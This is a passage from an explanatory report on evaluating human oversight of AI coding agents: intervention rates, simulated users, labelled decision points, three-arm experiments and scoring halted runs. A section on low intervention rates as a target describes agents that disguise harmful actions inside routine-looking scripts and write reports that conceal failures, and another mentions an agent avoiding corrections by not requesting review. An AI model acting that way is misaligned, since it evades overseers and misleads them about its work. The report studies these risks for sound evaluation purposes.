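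The claim is still plausible, since people who have watched an agent fail many times may well recognise the signs. A direct test would insert the same harmless imitations of dangerous actions into the auto-approved sessions of new and experienced users, then compare how many each group stopped before they took effect. The test would have to account for programming skill, which could otherwise make experience with agents look more useful than it is.

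### When a low intervention rate becomes the target

A company might be tempted to reward its developers, or train its agent, for a low intervention rate. The careful overseer from the earlier example refuses 60% of the harmful actions they can recognise and 2% of the harmless ones. The original agent takes 50 harmful actions in 1,000. One new version takes only ten, while another still takes 50 but hides 40 of them inside scripts that look routine, so the overseer refuses those no more often than harmless actions. The overseer would refuse about 26 actions in 1,000 from either new version, down from 49 for the original.

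| Version | Expected refusals | Harmful actions executed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49 (4.9%) | 20 |
| Fewer harmful actions | 26 (2.6%) | 4 |
| Same number, 40 disguised | 26 (2.6%) | 43 |

The two new versions have the same refusal rate, but one does about a fifth of the original's damage and the other does more than twice as much. A company that chose versions by refusal rate would have no reason to prefer the safer one.

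If training rewards runs that nobody interrupts, it rewards whatever makes interruptions less likely, whether that is better work, a vaguer description or a risky command inside a script. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Mitchell and colleagues warn that training on human feedback could create a feedback loop that reinforces the effects of poor oversight. They also cite evidence that agents sometimes produce reports that conceal failures. An overseer who believes such a report won't object, and the training process would count the run as a success.

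Developers can also lower the intervention rate without changing the agent, by writing rules that remove permission prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to let nearly any code run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

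Planted faults would expose an overseer who had stopped reading, but not the disguised version in the table, because the overseer would still catch 60% of faults planted in plain view. An audit of accepted actions would expose the disguised version. In a random sample of 200, an auditor who examined what each action did would expect to find about one harmful action if the agent were the safer version and about nine if it were the disguised one. The auditor has to work from the files, network records and other effects, because the agent's summary may omit the same things the overseer missed.

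The share of consequential actions that reached a person would show the effect of broad permission rules. Later reversals, such as reverted code and restored files, would show harm that users discovered after approving an action. Anthropic measured outcomes another way, by comparing sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a severe harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, against 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is more informative than one of refusal rates, but users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

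An evaluator can also measure disclosure, the share of consequential choices that the agent told the user about. AgentMonBench's planted changes suit this test because the evaluator knows what the agent should have mentioned. But an agent could score perfectly by reporting hundreds of trivial choices along with the important ones, which would bring back approval fatigue in another form. Evaluators should therefore record the number of reports per run alongside the disclosure rate.

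## Simulated users and labelled decision points as substitutes

Planted faults and audits take people's time, and few teams can repeat them for every new version of an agent. Researchers have two less time-consuming substitutes. A simulated user is a language model that plays the person in a session and objects to the agent's work. A labelled decision point is a recorded moment just before an agent acts, marked to show whether someone should allow the action or intervene.

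### Turning old sessions into repeatable tasks

A recorded session can't simply be replayed with a new agent. If the original user wrote "you forgot the refunds" and the new agent remembered them, the message no longer makes sense. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to decide after each turn whether the original user's objections apply to the new agent's work.

They started with 11,260 recorded coding sessions, about half of them from *SWE-chat*, and reduced them to 109 tasks in three steps:

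1. Fixed rules removed sessions that lacked several user messages, code changes or an identifiable public repository. They also removed sessions in which the person had written most of the final change.
2. A language model rejected sessions whose main result depended on something outside the repository, such as a deployment, a live service or private credentials.
3. For each remaining session, a coding agent restored the repository to a fixed earlier version in a sandbox, wrote tests, and wrote instructions for the simulated user.

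The selection makes the tasks repeatable, but it discards many of the sessions that matter most for oversight, including those where people took over much of the work and those where the agent could do damage outside its folder.

After each agent turn, the simulated user receives a summary of that turn. It also has the original user's goals, the conditions under which that user objected, and its own earlier messages. It chooses one of five actions: stay silent, ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement, or tell the agent to check something external. By default, it stays silent and the agent continues.

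If the disk-space session were one of these tasks, the agent would run `rm -r old_results` and finish its turn before the simulated user learned that the directory was gone. The simulated user could then ask for the measurements back, which is pushback, but it could not refuse the command or halt it partway, because Wu and colleagues' simulator can't interrupt a turn. The simulator also can't edit files, so the benchmark contains no takeovers.

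### Corrections and task success

Wu and colleagues score the work and the supervision separately. For the work, a model judges the final repository against a weighted list of goals, which is the same for every agent, and a run passes if it scores at least 0.85. For the supervision, they count the simulated user's objections:

User Correction = corrections + 0.2 × nudges

A correction is a statement that the work is wrong, incomplete or off track. A nudge only implies doubt, for example through a sceptical question. One correction and two nudges give a total of 1.4. New requirements and approvals don't count, which makes this a better measure of the agent's faults than the broad definition of pushback in *SWE-chat*.

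| Agent's model | Runs passed | User Correction per run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 |

Models that passed more often needed fewer corrections, with a correlation of −0.92. Because there are only seven models, the usual 95% interval is wide, from about −0.99 to −0.54. Without MiniMax-2.7, the correlation weakens to −0.81. The order reverses in the middle of the table, where the two GLM models passed less often than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 but needed slightly fewer corrections. The number of corrections can distinguish a strong agent from a weak one, but probably not two agents of similar ability.

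The design also produces some of the correlation, because the original session supplies both the judge's goals and the simulated user's objections. An agent that misses a requirement is therefore likely to lose marks and receive a correction for the same omission. The correlation is good evidence that the two measures detect the same failings, but weaker evidence that real developers would correct these agents at these rates.

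### How realistic the simulated users are

Wu and colleagues showed four annotators pairs of sessions, one with a real user and one with the simulated user, and asked them to pick the real one. In 312 judgements, the annotators picked the simulated session 46% of the time (95% interval 40.5% to 51.6%). Guessing would give 50%, so they could barely tell the two apart, if at all.

This test shows only that the messages look plausible. A session with two missing objections can still look natural, so the test can't show whether the simulated user objects as often as a person would, or at the same moments. In a separate check, the simulator restated roughly 70–75% of the original users' requests, by a weighted measure. That share was similar for all seven models, which makes the comparison between agents fairer, but some original requests never reached the agent. In some of those cases, the agent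 may have done the work without being asked.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated users on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests for an airline and a shop while a language model plays the customer. In the study, 451 people and 31 models played the customer in the same 165 tasks, with the same agent.

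The simulated customers were more cooperative than people. They gave more information at the start, and when something went wrong they tended to suggest an alternative instead of complaining. As a simulated customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, against 15.3% for people, and only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, against 29.0% for people. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

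One of their examples closely resembles a permission prompt. The agent found the wrong flight reservation and asked a human customer to confirm changes to it. The customer answered "No" and then twice wrote "Wrong reservation". When GPT-4o played the customer in the same task, it apologised for the confusion and told the agent to add three bags to a reservation that the agent had just said didn't match the trip. A log of that conversation would show an approval at a point where the human customer refused.

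Telling a simulated user to be more difficult doesn't reliably make it more like a person. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, its politeness moved closer to the human level, but the share of its messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. Its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index.

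These people were acting out a customer service task, and Zhou and colleagues caution that the results may not extend to coding. A simulator built on a real developer's objections may also be less compliant than one given only a task description. Still, the bias is worrying for anyone measuring oversight, because an overly agreeable simulated user makes an agent appear to need less supervision than it does.

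*SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) adds a second model that checks each simulated message before the agent receives it. The message must fit the task and the assigned type of user, and be clear enough to act on. This should catch a simulator that drifts off the task, but it might also reject a bare "No", which is what the human customer wrote. The pilot covers only 11 tasks, with three types of user based on *SWE-chat*. In one task, a vague user led the agent to fix the intended bug but break ten tests that had previously passed, while the two more specific users got a working fix.

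### Corrections that depend on the simulator

In the benchmark *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), the simulated user opens with a brief, vague request and reveals the remaining requirements one at a time as it reviews the work. After the opening request, it speaks only when the agent sends it a message. Before it replies, it can search the agent's files and read the changes, so it depends less on the agent's account than a simulator that reads a summary. The 75 tasks come from three existing coding benchmarks. The best agents solved about half of them when given full instructions at the start, but only about a quarter with the simulated user.

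Many of this user's objections are weak evidence of the agent's judgement. In a sample exchange from its instructions, the user complains that a function is named `NewPool` instead of `NewBufferPool`. The complaint is worded as a correction, but it supplies a requirement that the agent had no way to know. In some runs, the user never mentioned a requirement that the tests checked. Such omissions made up about 12% of the causes that Raghavendra and colleagues assigned to failed runs, and the researchers describe them as likely benchmark errors.

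An agent can also avoid corrections by not asking for a review. Kimi K2.6 usually submitted its work after the first correction. With one of the two simulators, it averaged about three exchanges per task, while the other agents averaged between six and eight. It solved only 14.7% of the tasks, yet judged by the number of corrections, it would seem to need the least supervision. A simulator that can speak after every turn, as in SWE-Together, is harder to avoid.

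Raghavendra and colleagues ran every agent with two different models in the user's role:

| Agent's model | Solved, Opus 4.7 as user | Solved, GPT 5.5 as user | Exchanges, Opus 4.7 as user | Exchanges, GPT 5.5 as user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 25.3% | 24.0% | 7.0 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.7% | 30.7% | 6.9 | 11.8 |

The leading agent changes with the simulator, though the gaps are only two and five tasks out of 75 and could be due to chance. The simulator had a clearer effect on the number of exchanges, which rose by at least 70% for both agents because GPT 5.5 revealed requirements over more turns. Correction counts are therefore comparable only if the same simulator, with the same instructions, reviewed both agents.

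### Scripted edits while the agent works

A benchmark can imitate part of a takeover by changing the agent's files during a run. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Touch* that 59.0% of sessions in *SWE-chat* contain code changes by the user, so an agent will often come across code it didn't write. Their software waits until the agent reads or edits a relevant part of the code, then changes that part and sends a message attributing the change to the user.

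Each edit is deliberately wrong. The researchers kept an edit only if the tests failed with it alone, passed with the known solution, and failed again with both applied. To pass the tests, the agent must therefore notice the edit and replace it. On 200 bug-fixing tasks, the edits lowered the success rate of nine models by an average of 7.7 percentage points. The losses ranged from 1.3 points for GPT 5.5 to 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder-480B. In 63.3% of the failed runs, the agent left the user's faulty code in place.

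These results help evaluate how an agent behaves when a person hands control back. They don't show when people take over, because a rule sets the timing. Real users presumably edit code to help, so an agent that defers to the user's edits might do well with a competent developer even though it would do badly here.

### How SWE-Intervene labels a decision point

With a labelled decision point, nobody has to play the user. The evaluator freezes a recorded run just before an action and asks what should happen next. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, collected 6,923 such points in a dataset called SWE-Intervene. They took 2,383 from *SWE-chat* and the rest from two other collections of coding-agent trajectories. Each point includes the task, the history so far, the exact proposed action and one of three labels:

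- **Allow:** the action goes ahead.
- **Redirect:** the harness withholds the action and tells the agent what to correct.
- **Hard pause:** the run stops until a person supplies information, authorisation or a preference.

GPT-5.5 assigned the labels under the researchers' guidelines, based on whether intervening would make the agent more likely to complete the task. A clumsy action therefore gets "allow" if the agent is already correcting its own mistake.

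Human reviewers then checked 2,252 proposed interventions and rejected 570 of them (25.3%), usually because the agent could recover alone or because the pause came too early. This check improved the labels, but the reviewers looked mainly for unnecessary interventions, so they had little chance of finding actions that GPT-5.5 had wrongly allowed. They also saw the existing label and kept it unless there was clear evidence against it, which probably made them agree with the model more often than they would have in a blind review.

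Hard pauses are rare in ordinary trajectories, so Zhao and colleagues added cases from *SWE-chat* in which the agent had used its question tool. They removed the question and the user's answer, and labelled the moment before the question as a hard pause. These cases show when an agent needed help and asked for it, but not when a person would have pressed the stop key. The labels in CowCorpus, by contrast, record when people took over.

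Judging actions only by whether they threaten task completion also leaves out many reasons for a refusal. A labeller who applied this criterion to the disk-space task would probably allow the agent to delete `old_results`, just as the test script passed that run.

### What the trained model achieved

Zhao and colleagues used 5,680 of the points to train HiSentinel, a small model that reads each proposed action and allows it, redirects the agent or pauses the run. On the 1,243 points held back for testing, the larger of two versions scored 79.0 out of 100 for recognising interventions, on a measure that combines precision and recall. GPT-5.5 labelled both sets, so this score mostly reflects how well HiSentinel reproduces GPT-5.5's judgements. On RootSE, a separate benchmark of failed coding runs, HiSentinel identified the exact step of the first decisive error in only 9.8% of runs, though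 the other methods tested with the same underlying model did worse.

HiSentinel's effect on an agent's work is stronger evidence. With it, the coding model Qwen3-Coder solved 22 of 50 bug-fixing tasks (44%) instead of 15 (30%). The model solved eight tasks it had failed without HiSentinel and failed one it had solved. A split this uneven would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the interventions had no effect. On 100 tasks with important details missing, its success rate rose from 23% to 33%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved less, from 60% to 66% on the first set and from 58% to 61% on the second.

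HiSentinel intervened 242 times in Qwen3-Coder's 50 bug-fixing runs. Zhao and colleagues judged 109 interventions beneficial, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. When HiSentinel paused a run, another model played the user instead of a person, and gave only the facts the agent had asked for. The experiment therefore shows that automatic interventions can help an agent, but not how a human overseer would have used the same opportunities.

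### Labels made with knowledge of the outcome

GPT-5.5 and the human reviewers could see what happened after each action, which someone at a permission prompt can't, so the labels are a poor standard for scoring people's decisions.

Suppose 100 recorded runs look identical until the agent proposes an installation script, and the script then breaks the project in 20 of them. A labeller who relies on the outcomes marks 20 points "redirect" and 80 "allow". An overseer who refuses half of the scripts will, on average, refuse half of the 20 and half of the 80, because they have the same information in all 100 cases. Their hit rate and false-alarm rate will both be 50%. By the measures of the previous section, even an overseer who read the available evidence perfectly would score no better than one who guessed.

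The guidelines reduce this problem by requiring concrete evidence that the action threatens the task, but that evidence can include the outcome. A bad decision can also look harmless by luck, for example if the recording ends before anyone misses the deleted measurements.

Each recording contains only one continuation, so its outcome can't show whether an intervention would have helped. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and call their labels judgements informed by hindsight, not measured differences between outcomes. To measure the difference, an evaluator would have to restart the agent from the same point several times with and without the intervention. If the agent finished the task in six of ten runs when left alone and in nine of ten after a redirection, the estimated benefit would be 30 percentage points. At 20 runs per point, the whole dataset would require 138,460 runs.

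Using hindsight is easier to defend in training. HiSentinel learned partly from a larger model that was given the outcomes, but it is given only the past when it makes a decision. With a larger model that wasn't given the outcomes, the success rate was 36% instead of 44%, a difference of four tasks that could be due to chance.

For scoring people, it would be better to have each labeller judge the action first without knowing the outcome and then knowing it. The first label is a fair standard for the overseer, and the change between the two shows how much the outcome influenced the labeller. Zhao and colleagues took a similar precaution by judging HiSentinel's interventions only on what had happened beforehand, because a lucky continuation could make poor advice look good.

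### Model reviewers and an assumed fatigue curve

*Oversight Has a Capacity* also uses labelled actions but replaces the reviewers with models and formulas. Its sole author labelled 125 actions by a coding agent as safe, needing approval, or blocked. The set favours hard cases, such as disguised deletion commands and harmless commands that look dangerous.

Three versions of a language model then labelled the same actions, one prompted to be cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 means reviewers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 means they always agree. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one labelled 45 safe.

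The paper concludes that no single correct label exists for such actions. This is plausible, but three models instructed to have different attitudes are weak evidence for it. Other prompts could have produced much higher or lower agreement, and none of these figures measures how much human reviewers would agree. The paper presents the personas as a stand-in for people and the 0.52 as an estimate.

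The fatigue curve is an assumption as well. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action at review number *n* is:

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, half at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onwards. In the simulation, sending every action to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through.

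The advantage of sending fewer actions follows from the formula. If C were 125, the reviewer would never tire within this set, and reviewing everything would let nothing through. The paper also simulates an attacker who hides a malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. A guard that sends 88% of the harmless actions for review sends 44 of them, so the malicious action is the 45th to be reviewed and has a 40% chance of approval. This figure also follows from the assumed slope.

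In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, which suggests that the reviewer assumed in the simulation starts out far too reliable. The author calls the curve a modelling result and says that a study with people should replace it. Until then, the simulation is a good reason to test whether fewer prompts improve oversight, but not a basis for choosing how many to show.

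### Signals that still need people

| Method | What it restores | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user in SWE-Together | Pushback after a turn | Refusals at prompts, halts and takeovers; how often real users object |
| Simulated user in SWE-Interact | Pushback, and answers when the agent asks | The same, plus objections that users raise before the agent asks for a review |
| Scripted edits in SWE-Touch | The agent's response to a change in its files | When people take over, why, and what they change |
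| Labels in SWE-Intervene | Moments at which stopping an action might help the task | Whether a person would stop it, including for reasons unrelated to the task |
| Personas and formula in *Oversight Has a Capacity* | Hypothetical approvals under stated assumptions | Agreement between reviewers, and the real course of fatigue |

KnowU-Bench already includes simulated refusals. Developers could add simulated halts by querying the simulator after every tool call instead of after every turn. Agents in Anthropic's data average about ten actions per prompt, so this would take roughly ten times as many queries.

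Such a benchmark could test whether an agent stops properly and what it does next, but it couldn't predict how often people would halt the agent. A simulator that receives every tool call processes each one immediately, whereas a developer may be reading email when the deletion starts.

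## Designing and scoring an evaluation with human overseers

An evaluator has to recruit people to find out how often they would stop an agent and whether stopping it helps. Jarmak points out that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about reviewing suggestions carry over to agents that act on their own, although people often assume they do. A randomised experiment could test this directly by giving one agent the same tasks under three kinds of supervision.

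### One agent, three kinds of supervision

| Arm | While the agent works | What the overseer can do during a turn |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-approval | Every action executes at once, and the overseer can't see the agent's progress | Nothing |
| Approval | The harness waits for an answer before each consequential action | Refuse the action or halt the agent |
| Monitoring | Every action executes at once, and the overseer has a live view | Halt the agent |

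In all three arms, the overseer writes the requests, reads the results and can object after each turn. Nobody can edit commands or take over, because the agent would then be scored as passing even if a person had finished the job by hand.

A computer assigns each participant to one arm at random, so people can't choose the supervision that suits their work. It should also balance the arms by participants' experience with agents, because experience affects how often people interrupt. Having everyone try all three arms would take fewer people, but what happened in one arm could change how they supervised in the next.

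The model version, system prompt, tools, starting files and tests stay the same across the arms. Zhu and Cai stress that a redesigned interface can change what the same model achieves, so even small differences between them matter. A product's built-in permission modes may therefore be unsuitable. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, also discourages questions, so comparing it with Manual mode would change two things at once. The time limit should count only the agent's working time, or runs in the approval arm will time out while the agent waits for a person.

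The harness should mark the same kinds of action as consequential in every arm, even though it asks for permission in only one, so that the evaluator can use the same denominator for all of them. Planted faults give a known number of harmful actions to catch. The log needs the fields described earlier for permission prompts.

### Instructions and pay

Overseers in every arm should get the same description of the task and of what the agent is allowed to access or change, then a practice run with the controls they will use. Telling them to look for errors would make them more alert than they are at work, and telling them to save time would make them less alert.

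Paying overseers per finished task would reward them for approving everything, while paying them per refusal would reward them for rejecting harmless actions. An hourly wage avoids both problems, but overseers then lose nothing if the agent destroys something. A modest bonus could give them some stake in the outcome if it follows the same rule in every arm and accounts for damage as well as finished work.

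Participants could also make some of the files themselves. Someone who has spent half an hour entering measurements in `old_results`, and knows they will need them the next day, has a real reason to refuse the deletion.

A participant with nothing else to do will watch the agent closely, whereas a developer usually has other work. Giving everyone a second paid task, such as answering messages, would make the monitoring arm much more realistic and give people in the auto-approval arm something to do while the agent works.

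### Outcomes to report together

A single success rate can't describe what supervision achieves. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) distinguish three outcomes in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. A run achieves task completion if the final state meets the goal. Policy-compliant completion also requires the agent to take only authorised actions and respect the task's constraints. Safe termination allows the agent to abstain or hand the problem to someone else in a way the task permits.

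An agent that frees disk space by deleting `old_results` completes its task, but not compliantly. If the overseer halts it before the deletion, the task is unfinished but the measurements in `old_results` are safe. The evaluator could reasonably count that as safe termination too, even though a person ended the run.

Here are invented results for 100 runs in each arm. A halted run is one that the overseer stopped and did not restart.

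| | Auto-approval | Approval | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 73 | 74 | 70 |
| Failed the tests | 27 | 20 | 15 |
| Halted | 0 | 6 | 15 |
| Passed with no unauthorised action | 62 | 71 | 65 |
| Runs in which a harmful action took effect | 24 | 8 | 13 |
| Overseer's time per run | 5 min | 22 min | 14 min |

Approval gains only one more pass than auto-approval and takes more than four times the human effort, but it reduces the number of runs with harm from 24 to 8. The extra 1,700 minutes of supervision average 106 minutes for each harmful run avoided. Monitoring takes 82 minutes for each one it avoids, and moving from monitoring to approval takes 160 minutes for each additional one. That is a lot of supervision to prevent a lost cache, but not much to prevent a large payment to the wrong account.

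The evaluator should report refusals, pushback, recall on planted faults and stop delay together. With so many outcomes, at least one could easily differ between arms by chance, so the evaluator should name the main outcome before the experiment starts.

### How many turns the experiment needs

Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether people interrupt the agent more often when they monitor it than when they approve its actions. Anthropic's rates for new and experienced users, 5% and about 9% of turns, are a reasonable guess at the size of the difference. The usual formula for the number of turns in each arm is:

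n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value z₁ = 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that if the rates were really equal, the experiment would wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. The value z₂ = 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The result is:

n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0819) / 0.0016 ≈ 635 turns per arm

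This calculation treats turns as independent. With 20 turns per session and a within-session correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 19 = 2.9, so each arm needs about 1,840 turns, or 92 sessions. The correlation of 0.1 is a guess. Each arm would need about 1,240 turns at a correlation of 0.05 and about 3,050 at 0.2, so a small pilot to estimate the correlation is worth running.

If each person supervises one session, the evaluator needs 92 people per arm. If each person instead supervises three sessions, and all 60 of their turns have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the design effect rises to 6.9 and each arm needs about 4,380 turns from 73 people. The evaluator would recruit 19 fewer people per arm but pay for more than twice as much supervision.

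An experiment large enough to compare interruptions may still be too small to show whether they improve the work. If each session counts as one run, 92 runs per arm give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 70% to 87%. Detecting a rise from 70% to 80% would take about 290 runs per arm. Changes in harm can be easier to detect. If the share of runs with harm falls from 24% to 8%, as in the invented results, only 79 runs per arm are needed. If the evaluator compares all three pairs of arms and divides the 5% significance level among them, each of these sample sizes grows by about a third.

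### Scoring halted runs

In the monitoring arm, 70 runs passed, 15 failed and overseers halted 15. The success rate depends on how the evaluator treats the halted runs.

| Treatment of halted runs | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 70/100 | 70% |
| Drop them | 70/85 | 82% |
| Treat their outcome as unknown | 70/100 to 85/100 | 70% to 85% |

Counting halts as failures correctly measures how often the user ended up with finished work. But it gives the same score to a run that was halted before it destroyed a database as to a run that destroyed one, so evaluators also need to report the number of harmful runs.

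Dropping the halted runs is much harder to defend, because it assumes that they would have passed as often as the others. People often interrupt because the agent is wrong or stuck, so those runs would probably have failed more often than the rest.

Excluding halted runs can greatly distort an agent's score. If an agent would pass 70 of 100 tasks with nobody stopping it, and an overseer halts 15 of the 30 runs that would have failed, dropping those 15 raises the score from 70% to 82%. If a more watchful overseer halted all 30, dropping them would raise the score to 100%, though the agent would be no better. Excluding halted runs can also remove successful ones, because some people stop an agent once they have enough help to continue alone.

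The monitoring arm's range of 70% to 85% requires no assumption about why people stopped, but it may be too wide for comparing two arms. The approval arm's range is 74% to 80%. If every halted run would have failed in the monitoring arm and passed in the approval arm, approval would lead by 10 points. In the reverse case, monitoring would lead by 11. These limits don't yet allow for chance.

### Resuming a copy without the person

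The evaluator can narrow the range by finding out what the agent would have done next. This requires the harness to save the model's context and the state of the files and services before each action. After a halt, the evaluator uses a sandbox to restore the last snapshot taken before the stop signal, then lets the copy finish under auto-approval. The copy's context must not include the interruption marker, because it indicates that a user objected.

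The agent's output varies, so it is better to run several copies from each halt. If four of ten copies pass, the halted run contributes 0.4 of a pass. The ten copies still count as one case when the evaluator calculates a confidence interval.

If the 15 halted runs contribute a total of three passes, the estimated success rate without those final halts is 73%, the same as in the auto-approval arm. This agreement would be a good check on both figures. If the resumed copies raised the monitoring arm's rate well above 73%, one likely reason would be that each copy keeps the explanations the overseer gave earlier in the session.

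The copies also show what the halts prevented. If a copy goes on to send customer data to the wrong address, the overseer was right to stop the run. If all ten copies finish cleanly, the halt was probably unnecessary, unless the overseer objected to something the tests don't cover. A copy that deletes `old_results` will pass the tests, so an auditor should also check the copies for unauthorised actions.

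The sandbox must not have access to real services. Wang and colleagues report that, in current frameworks for saving and restoring agents, a restored agent can repeat actions it had already taken, including payments. Conventional software prevents this by attaching a key to each request so that the service recognises a duplicate. But a restored agent's model writes the request again, possibly in different words, so a key derived from the wording may not match the original. The sandbox therefore needs stand-in services, which must start in the state the real ones were in at the halt. Otherwise the agent might look for an email it had sent, find nothing and send it again.

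Resuming a run from the halt tests whether the agent would have recovered by itself, but not whether an earlier correction would have saved the run. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that the original fault typically entered 18% of the way through, long before the failure became visible. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it. These figures can't show how often agents recover, because the sample contains only failures, but they suggest that a person who waits for visible trouble will often halt an agent long after it went wrong.

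An evaluator could instead restart the agent from just before the fault. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would follow again, so a useful test would also have to include the person's correction.

### The cost of review in the READY study

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ask how much human review an agent needs to reach a required level of reliability. They ran 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. One kind of audit checks whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the patient's record, gives one of four verdicts and states its confidence. If its confidence is below a threshold, the case goes to a human reviewer; otherwise the verdict stands.

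The reliability of the agent and reviewers together is:

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the agent's accuracy on those cases, and h is the share of reviewed cases that the reviewers get right. The researchers chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified at the 76% target only if the lower 95% confidence limit for R reached 76%.

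| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's accuracy without review, first half | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent for review, second half | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Agent's accuracy on accepted cases (from the formula) | 78% | 84% |
| Reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy at which the system qualifies | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The two agents are almost equally accurate, but Sonnet 5's confidence better separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones. In 1,000 audits, people would review 96 fewer cases from Sonnet 5 and still get a more reliable result. An ordinary benchmark score would not show this difference, which could matter a great deal to a hospital paying clinicians to do the reviews.

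The exact gap is less certain. Both systems finish well above 76%, partly because the researchers aimed five points higher when choosing thresholds. This margin raised the share of policies that qualified from 46% to 95% across all the targets tested. Some agents also use so few confidence values that no threshold comes close to the target. Qwen-3.7-Plus has the same accuracy as MiniMax-M3 on the first half of the cases and a better confidence signal, yet it needs review on 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets. They selected GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 to illustrate their point, but did so before seeing the results on the second half.

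A more serious limitation is that no reviewer took part, and the researchers assumed that people would get 90% of the reviewed cases right. In the experiment with four approval interfaces described earlier, people using the best one made the right decision about 81% of the time. That was a different task, and clinicians might do better, but the cases an agent is unsure about may be harder than average. If reviewers got only 80% right, GPT-5.4 would no longer qualify, while Sonnet 5 still would. Gemini-3.1-Pro qualifies only by sending every case to a person, so its 90% reliability is the assumed accuracy of the reviewers.

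The study could try many thresholds on the same saved runs because review came after the agent had finished. Approval and monitoring change what the agent does next, so each has to be tested in live runs or simulations. Chatrath and colleagues leave this to future work. The three-arm experiment would provide such runs and measure reviewer accuracy.

Human review can cost more than running the agent. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion article by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of a customer-service banking agent, and the model's tokens 20–25%. At that share, reducing review by a quarter, roughly the gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, would save 17–18% of the variable costs. The executive asks the industry for evidence of where intervention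 catches serious problems, changes what the agent does, or only adds delay. A bank could get this evidence by running the three arms on its own tasks.

### Consent and redaction

A manager could use a log of human decisions to judge individual developers, perhaps unfairly. Before the experiment, the evaluator should tell participants what the software records, including decision times and the contents of the screen. Participants should also know who will see the data, how long the evaluator will keep it and how they can withdraw. Employees may not feel free to refuse their own employer, so it is better if someone outside their management recruits them and the employer receives only group results.

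Planted faults complicate consent because announcing them would spoil the test. A reasonable compromise is to tell participants beforehand that the evaluator is withholding some details, explain the faults afterwards, and let participants withdraw their data. In field studies, the log may also contain information about customers who never consented. Laboratory studies can avoid this by using invented files.

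If the evaluator redacts a log by replacing every folder name with the same word, nobody can tell whether the agent went back to the folder that the developer had refused to delete. Consistent codes preserve this evidence. For example, `old_results` becomes `folder_7` everywhere in the log. Each overseer also keeps one code, so an analyst can still group decisions by person. The evaluator can delete passwords and keys entirely. Replacing clock times with seconds since the start of the session preserves decision times and stop delays while making it harder to match a session to someone's calendar.

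A person needs to read the reasons overseers type for refusing before the records are shared, because a phrase such as "only copy of last year's measurements" might identify a laboratory. Replacing names with codes doesn't make people anonymous, since colleagues in a team of 20 may recognise the one person who refuses everything. The evaluator should therefore share a redacted copy and keep the original under restricted access, at least until the audit is over.

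### Logging and stopping under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. These requirements would normally not apply to a coding agent that tidies a folder, but they could apply to an agent that screens job applicants. Three of the Act's articles are directly relevant to refusals and halts.

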